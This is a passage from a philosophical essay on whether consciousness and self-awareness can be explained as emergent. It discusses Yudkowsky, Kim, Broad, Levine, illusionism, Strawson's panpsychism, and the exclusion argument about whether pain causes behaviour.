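Hofstadter thinks there is no such number, because consciousness comes in degrees. He jokingly measures it in "hunekers", of which an adult person has about a hundred and a mosquito almost none. The five units would then have even less than a mosquito, and practically no symbols. A gradual scale avoids an arbitrary threshold, and many differences in nature are gradual. For example, nobody can say exactly how many water molecules make a liquid, although a few are not enough and a glassful is.

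Physicists can explain how many molecules together behave as a liquid. A theory that attributes consciousness to a system's size needs a similar explanation of what the additional units contribute. This is easy to explain for some abilities, since a larger network can use the same information about itself for more tasks, report it in more ways and discover more of its own mistakes. It is much harder to explain why doing more of this should produce experience if doing a little of it does not.

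One could also accept that the tiny network is conscious, much as Tononi accepted that a large grid of gates could be. But even if our intuitions about such systems are unreliable, that is no reason to think the five units have experiences.

A theorist can also say that the conditions apply only to brains. The theory then explains why a person, who is already capable of awareness, is aware of one thing and not another. This is a respectable aim for a scientific theory, and it answers the argument by conceding that the conditions are incomplete. Byrnes avoids the problem in a similar way, by trying to explain only what people say about their minds and not experience itself.

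The argument is much weaker against these theories as accounts of first-person self-awareness in the functional sense. It is not absurd to say that five units have a trace of it, just as a chicken has primitive self-knowledge when it pecks at the corn in front of it. The network's record is about its own attention, comes from inside the network, and controls what the network does next. The "I" sign adds very little, because the network would behave the same way if the sign read "it".

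## Whether emergence explains experience

Few people would believe that five units connected to an illuminated sign have experiences. Someone who thinks that minds emerge from simple parts can answer that experience emerges only in much larger and better integrated networks. That could be true, but saying that experience "emerges" doesn't explain what the extra units do to produce it.

### An empty label

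In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that calling anything emergent fails to explain it. Saying that a market crash is not a quark wouldn't explain the crash, and Yudkowsky thinks that calling it emergent does no better, since everything bigger than a quark arises from the interactions of smaller things. He also argues that being told intelligence is emergent doesn't help anyone predict anything new about minds. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim (2006) had already complained that people, especially some scientists and science writers, were using the term too freely.

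*Reply to The Futility of Emergence* points out that "consciousness is an emergent phenomenon" conveys more than "consciousness is a phenomenon". For example, it suggests that consciousness doesn't belong to a single neuron or to a soul that exists apart from the brain. But ruling out a few causes is only a small part of an explanation, just as a doctor who rules out an infection hasn't yet explained a patient's rash.

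Yudkowsky objects to the noun "emergence", but he accepts "X emerges from Y" when Y is a specific, detailed model. The best reply to him is that accounts of weak emergence can supply such a model. In the Game of Life, anyone can derive when the R pentomino settles down from the rule and the starting pattern. Gordon's account of harvester ants is less exact, but it led her to expect that glass beads with the right smell would change what a colony did, which nobody could have worked out from the word "emergent" alone.

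Even a successful derivation may not give us much understanding. Running the Game of Life shows that the R pentomino settles down, but not why it takes so long. Mitchell and her colleagues understood their row of cells better once they described it in terms of moving boundaries between patches.

In a discussion of *Is Emergence Magic?*, a 2025 reply to Yudkowsky, one reader objects that Yudkowsky attacked weak versions of emergence and ignored its leading defenders. This seems fair, since Broad called a property emergent when nobody could deduce it from the parts, and so was not offering the word as an explanation. Yudkowsky's complaint applies most to people who call experience emergent and then feel they have explained it the way physicists explain the weather.

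The complaint doesn't apply to systemic self-knowledge, because researchers have working models of how ants and bricks get information about the whole. It applies only partly to first-person self-awareness, since we can explain how a robot finds out which body is its own. But nobody has a model from which we could derive that a system has experiences.

### What a full explanation would need

Kim (1999), in *Making Sense of Emergence*, sets out three steps for explaining a high-level property in terms of the parts. His main example is the gene:

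1. Define the property by its causal role. A gene is whatever passes characteristics from parents to offspring.
2. Find what plays that role, which turned out to be DNA.
3. Explain how it plays the role. Biologists did this by working out how DNA stores and transmits information.

Systemic self-knowledge fits this scheme well. A colony has this knowledge if a state inside the nest varies with how foraging is going and adjusts the number of ants that go out. The rate at which waiting ants meet returning foragers does both, and the experiments with beads and humidity have shown much of how it works. First-person self-awareness also fits in simple cases. We can define it as having information that comes from one's own sensors and guides one's own movements, and then look for the circuits responsible.

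We could treat pain in the same way if being in pain were just being in some state that results from tissue damage and causes winces and groans. But Kim thinks this definition leaves out how pain feels. If so, the explanation of the feeling fails at the first step, and Kim counts a property as emergent when its explanation fails there. He thinks the early emergentists were mostly wrong about chemistry and biology but probably right about felt qualities, which philosophers call qualia. He says engineers can design machines that perceive and reason, but nobody knows how to begin designing one that feels, except by copying a system that already does.

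### The mill and the archangel

In 1714 Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive, so large that a visitor could walk into it as if it were a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing one another but nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to something without parts, not to a machine.

Leibniz's mill argument is less convincing than it first appears. A visitor inside a giant mechanical calculator would also see only wheels pushing wheels, not addition. But if she noticed that each wheel moves the next one forward whenever it passes nine, she could work out that the machine adds. Leibniz therefore needs the stronger claim that even a visitor who understood every part of the mill couldn't work out that it perceives anything.

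In 1925, Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who could perceive the structure of atoms. The archangel could deduce the structure of ammonia and what ammonia would do to the nose and nerves of someone who sniffed it. But unless he had smelled it or someone had told him, he couldn't know that these changes would come with a smell, let alone that particular smell.

Kim distinguishes inductive from theoretical prediction. After meeting enough people who had smelled ammonia, the archangel could predict inductively that the next person would smell it too, and nobody denies that this kind of prediction works for experience. Theoretical prediction means deriving the result from knowledge of the parts alone, and the archangel can't do this for the smell. He could still derive that the person would step back, hold her nose and say "I can smell ammonia". The thought experiment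 therefore concerns only experience, not what a system can detect, do or report about itself.

In 1983 the philosopher Joseph Levine called this the explanatory gap. *Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence* (Feinberg and Mallatt, 2020) quotes a passage in which he grants that the concept of pain includes a causal role, such as making someone pull her hand away, but argues that nothing about the firing of the relevant nerve fibres makes it fit the feeling of pain better than some other feeling. Levine concluded only that we can't see how a physical process could be pain, not that pain is non-physical.

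The difficulty is best known as the hard problem of consciousness, the name Chalmers gave it in 1995. He contrasted it with the "easy" problems of finding the mechanisms behind what people can do, though he expected solving those to take a century or more.

### Denying that the archangel missed anything

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett accepted that there seem to be felt qualities but denied that there really are any. Keith Frankish defended a similar view in 2016 under the name "illusionism". On this view, when a woman smells ammonia, her brain monitors its own response and misrepresents it, in simplified form, as a private quality that words can't capture, but nothing in her has that quality. We then have to explain why people are so sure that they have such qualities, which is a question about mechanisms. Graziano's example of the man with a squirrel in his head uses the same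 strategy.

In *Realistic Monism*, Strawson (2006) calls the denial of experience "the strangest thing that has ever happened" in human thought. He argues that if someone seems to be having a rich experience of a Beethoven quartet, then she is having one, however her brain produces it.

An illusionist can answer that "seems" has two meanings. It can seem to a chess player that she is winning just because she is inclined to think so, without any special feeling. If this is the only sense in which felt qualities seem to exist, illusionism doesn't contradict itself. But a woman with toothache would have to accept that her pain lacks the felt quality she attributes to it, and very few people can believe this for long. Illusionists therefore need a detailed account of how the brain produces a judgement that is so hard to give up. Proposals like Graziano's are a start, and every other theory also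 has to explain why people say what they do about experience.

### One process and two ways of thinking about it

Other physicalists accept that experience is real and attribute the explanatory gap to our concepts. In the philosopher David Papineau's view, when we think about pain as a feeling, we often recall or imagine a faint version of it. We don't do this when we think about nerve fibres, so that thought seems to leave the pain out. But both thoughts could be about the same thing, just as a chemist's description of ammonia is about ammonia even though reading it doesn't reproduce the smell.

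On this view, we shouldn't ask why nerve activity produces pain. If Clark Kent is Superman, it makes no sense to ask why he is always in the same place as Superman, only why people thought they were two people.

Lewis's two gods give this reply some support, because we don't conclude from their ignorance of who they are that the world contains an extra ingredient called "being me". In 2001 Perry used his work on first-person beliefs to defend physicalism in roughly this way. The comparison is limited, though, because a god who finds out which god he is has nothing left to explain about his situation, while people who know that they are in pain can still wonder why nerve activity should feel like that.

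Chalmers objects to all replies of this kind. He imagines a creature physically identical to us but without experiences. If it would have the same special concepts, those concepts don't explain how we know what pain feels like, since the creature doesn't know this. If it wouldn't have them, our physical make-up doesn't explain why we do, and the explanatory gap returns. Papineau can answer that the creature is impossible, because if pain is a certain kind of nerve activity, nothing could have the activity without the pain. More brain research may not settle this disagreement, because both sides expect pain and nerve activity to occur together.

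### More biology

Feinberg and Mallatt, a neurologist and a biologist, think that ordinary biological emergence removes the scientific gap. They describe three levels, each of which builds on the one before:

| Level | First appearance | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Life | About 3.7 billion years ago | Metabolism, reproduction and a boundary between the organism and its surroundings |
| Simple nervous systems | About 580 million years ago | Fast signals, reflexes and coordinated movement |
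| Conscious brains | 560 to 520 million years ago | Many types of neurons, detailed sensory maps, and signals that mark things as good or bad |

They place vertebrates, arthropods (such as insects and crabs) and cephalopods (such as octopuses) at the third level, and most worms at the second. They summarise their theory as "Life + Special neurobiological features → Phenomenal consciousness". In their view, the emergence of consciousness differs from other emergence only in degree.

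The list may help us judge which animals are conscious. It also explains why some of these features would benefit animals, since a fish with a detailed map of its surroundings can find its way when there is nothing nearby to guide it. But the archangel could already have predicted this behavior. The arrow in the formula means only that a brain with such maps has experiences, without explaining why, much like the basic laws that Broad thought we could discover only by observation.

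Feinberg and Mallatt accept that an "experiential" gap remains between having an experience and observing someone else's brain. They are right that this gap is harmless, because we shouldn't expect reading about a headache to cause one. But Levine described a slightly different gap, which concerns why brain activity should feel any particular way. To close it, they could add that pain is identical to a certain kind of brain activity, but then their answer would depend mostly on Papineau's argument.

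They also limit their theory to explaining how an animal has any experience at all, and set self-consciousness aside. So even if the theory succeeded completely, it would not explain how an animal comes to know that its experiences are its own.

### Water from molecules that are not wet

People who think that experience emerges often compare it to liquidity, which water molecules have together but not individually. Strawson thinks the comparison shows why experience can't emerge in the same way. Water is liquid because its molecules slide past one another, and we can describe both the molecules and the liquid in terms of size, charge, position and motion. He thinks life can be explained in physical terms too. If a machine copied a child atom by atom, he argues, physics, chemistry and biology could explain how the copy's body works, but not what it experiences.

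His argument has four premises:

1. Experience is real, and everything real and concrete is physical.
2. Experience consists of physical things in certain arrangements, such as those in brains, with nothing added.
3. Emergence is never brute. If one thing emerges from another, something about the nature of the second must account for it.
4. Nothing about wholly non-experiential things could account for experience.

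It follows that at least some of the basic constituents of the physical world must already involve experience. Strawson thinks it would be odd if only some of them did, so he accepts panpsychism, the view that they all do. He doesn't think stones or tables have experiences of their own. According to Closer To Truth's *Strawson's Realistic Monism and Real Materialism*, his later statements of the view still rest on the claim that radical emergence is impossible.

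Strawson follows Bertrand Russell and the physicist Arthur Eddington in arguing that panpsychism doesn't conflict with physics. Physicists measure how particles behave and describe their mathematical structure. These descriptions don't cover what particles are like in themselves, so they don't rule out that particles involve experience.

Stubenberg, in *Consciousness and Its Place in Nature*, reviews a book with seventeen replies to Strawson. Several contributors think experience consists of brain processes that we can fully describe without mentioning experience. Strawson says this amounts to denying that experience exists, which contradicts his first premise. Georges Rey, one of these contributors, happily accepts the charge, but William Lycan rejects it.

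Frank Jackson questions whether a physicalist needs emergence in Strawson's demanding sense, since there might just be fundamental laws that connect certain complex arrangements of non-conscious things with consciousness. Stubenberg suspects that this is brute emergence, and he may be right. But Strawson's case against brute emergence is weaker than he suggests. He calls it a miracle, and defines a miracle as a violation of a law of nature. If consciousness arose according to a basic law, however surprising, it would not violate a law. Strawson also allows that the basic constituents of the world might have their properties for no further reason. A basic law that applied only to certain arrangements of billions of neurons would not be contradictory, but there is good reason to doubt it, because it would be unlike any law physicists have found.

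Daniel Stoljar objects to the fourth premise. He argues that if physics leaves us ignorant of what matter is like in itself, Strawson can't know what non-experiential matter could or couldn't do. We can know that two gases aren't wet without knowing whether they could combine to form something wet, as hydrogen and oxygen can. Strawson would reply that molecules can explain wetness but not experience. But he himself calls this an "unargued intuition", so the premise can't do much to persuade anyone who doesn't share it.

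The most serious difficulty with the conclusion is that even if every particle in a woman's brain has a tiny experience, we still have to explain why she has a single experience of tasting a lemon. This is James's combination problem, and Strawson admits that it applies to his view. Philip Goff argues that the step from many small experiences to one large one is also a kind of brute emergence, and perhaps just as unintelligible as the step from no experience to some. If so, panpsychism loses its main advantage. Sam Coleman, who is sympathetic to panpsychism, proposes that the small experiences don't belong to any subjects, which avoids combining billions of little subjects into a big one. But we would then need to explain how a subject arises from experiences that belong to nobody.

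Strawson answers that a few types of particle already combine to form things with remarkably different physical properties, so we should expect their experiences to do the same. This makes combination seem possible but doesn't explain it. We have the sort of explanation he demands for the physical cases, but not for how experiences combine.

Strawson's argument is only about experience. An electron with faint experience would presumably know nothing about itself, so even a panpsychist has to explain both systemic self-knowledge and first-person self-awareness by how the parts are organised.

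### Nothing left for experience to do

Suppose a woman touches a hot pan, feels pain and pulls her hand away. Kim argues that if her pain emerges from activity in her brain, the activity leaves the pain with nothing to do. We can state his exclusion argument in five steps:

1. Her pain is distinct from the brain activity that it emerges from.
2. The brain activity is sufficient to make her hand move.
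3. If an event has two distinct sufficient causes, and neither causes the other, it is overdetermined. An example is a window that two rocks hit at the same moment, when either would have broken it.
4. Our movements are not routinely overdetermined.
5. Therefore, her pain doesn't cause her hand to move.

The philosopher Karen Bennett (2024), in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, uses a similar list to sort the possible replies:

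| Reply | Step it rejects |
|---|---|
| Pain is nothing more than the brain activity (reductive physicalism) | 1 |
| Pain has causal powers of its own that physics leaves out (strong emergence) | 2 |
| Pain and its basis are too closely related to overdetermine anything (weak emergence) | 3 |
| Effects often have two causes of this kind, and it does no harm | 4 |
| Pain has no effects (epiphenomenalism) | None |

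Kim objects to the idea that a whole could cause one of its parts to be in a certain state at the very moment when the whole depends on that state. He isn't arguing that wholes never affect their parts. A falling one-kilogram vase can scatter air molecules in a way that none of its own molecules could. The problem he raises disappears if the whole affects the part later. A drop in a colony's foraging at ten o'clock can keep an ant at home at five past ten, although the drop consists of what individual ants were doing. The idea that information about the whole guides the parts requires only this delayed influence.

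Systemic self-knowledge also escapes the exclusion argument at step 1. If we define it by its role, then in each case it has exactly the causal powers of whatever plays that role. The ants' encounter rate and the colony's information about its foraging aren't rival causes of an ant staying home, because here the information consists in the encounter rate. The same is true of first-person self-awareness in its functional sense.

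Those who reject step 3 want to say something similar without treating the two causes as identical. Suppose a lift won't move if its load is over 300 kg, and the load is 352 kg. Being over 300 kg is enough to stop the lift, and so is being exactly 352 kg, but these aren't independent causes like two rocks hitting one window. Wilson explains such cases by saying that the higher-level property has only some of the causal powers of its basis. Karen Bennett compares this to two people paying a toll with one banknote from a shared piggy bank, where nobody has paid twice. But she questions whether we can count causal powers and sort them into sets, and she prefers a test that doesn't require this.

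According to her test, two causes overdetermine an effect only if each could have occurred without the other and would still have produced the effect. The two rocks meet this condition, since either could have hit the window alone. The two causes in the lift example don't, because a load of 352 kg must be over 300 kg. So by her test, pain and brain activity don't overdetermine their effect if the brain activity couldn't possibly occur without the pain.

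According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of weak emergence usually see the connection this way, whereas in strong emergence the connection depends on the laws of nature. If different laws would have given the woman the same brain activity without pain, and step 2 is correct, her hand would still have moved, so the test does not support a causal role for her pain. Whether the reply works for experience therefore depends on whether the explanatory gap is only in our concepts.

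Another debate about step 3 concerns what causes are. Many philosophers think that one thing causes another if changing the first, while holding other relevant factors fixed, would change the second. Michael Baumgartner objected that this account makes matters worse for pain, because we can't change a mental property while holding its physical basis fixed. By the same reasoning, being over 300 kg couldn't stop the lift, since we can't change whether a load is over 300 kg while keeping it at exactly 352 kg. James Woodward's response, which Blanchard (2023) identifies as the most influential, is to let the basis change along with the property. This seems right for the lift, and it is right for pain if pain depends on the brain as closely as being over 300 kg depends on the exact weight.

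A strong emergentist has to reject step 2 instead. Kim supports that step by arguing that the brain activity guarantees the pain, and the pain guarantees the movement, so the brain activity guarantees the movement. But on this argument the brain activity guarantees the movement only because the pain does, so we have little reason to deny the pain a role in causing the movement. Kim replies that the pain can't be an intermediate cause, because emergence is not a causal relation. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because the pain could still be what makes the difference to whether the movement happens.

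A better argument for step 2 is that physical effects in general seem to have sufficient physical causes. If pain had extra powers, some neurons would fire when physics and chemistry predicted that they wouldn't. Nobody has found such neurons, though researchers haven't measured every influence on a neuron in a working brain. Justin Tiehen has argued that using this principle to support physicalism is at best circular. Ney (2022) defends the argument against him in *Overdetermination and Causal Closure*.

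Epiphenomenalists accept all five steps. They think the woman with the burnt hand really is in pain, but that the pain doesn't cause her to pull her hand away or say "That hurts". She would say the same thing if the pain were missing and her brain activity were unchanged. This is hard to believe. It is also puzzling how people could know about their own experiences if those experiences had no influence on what they think about them.
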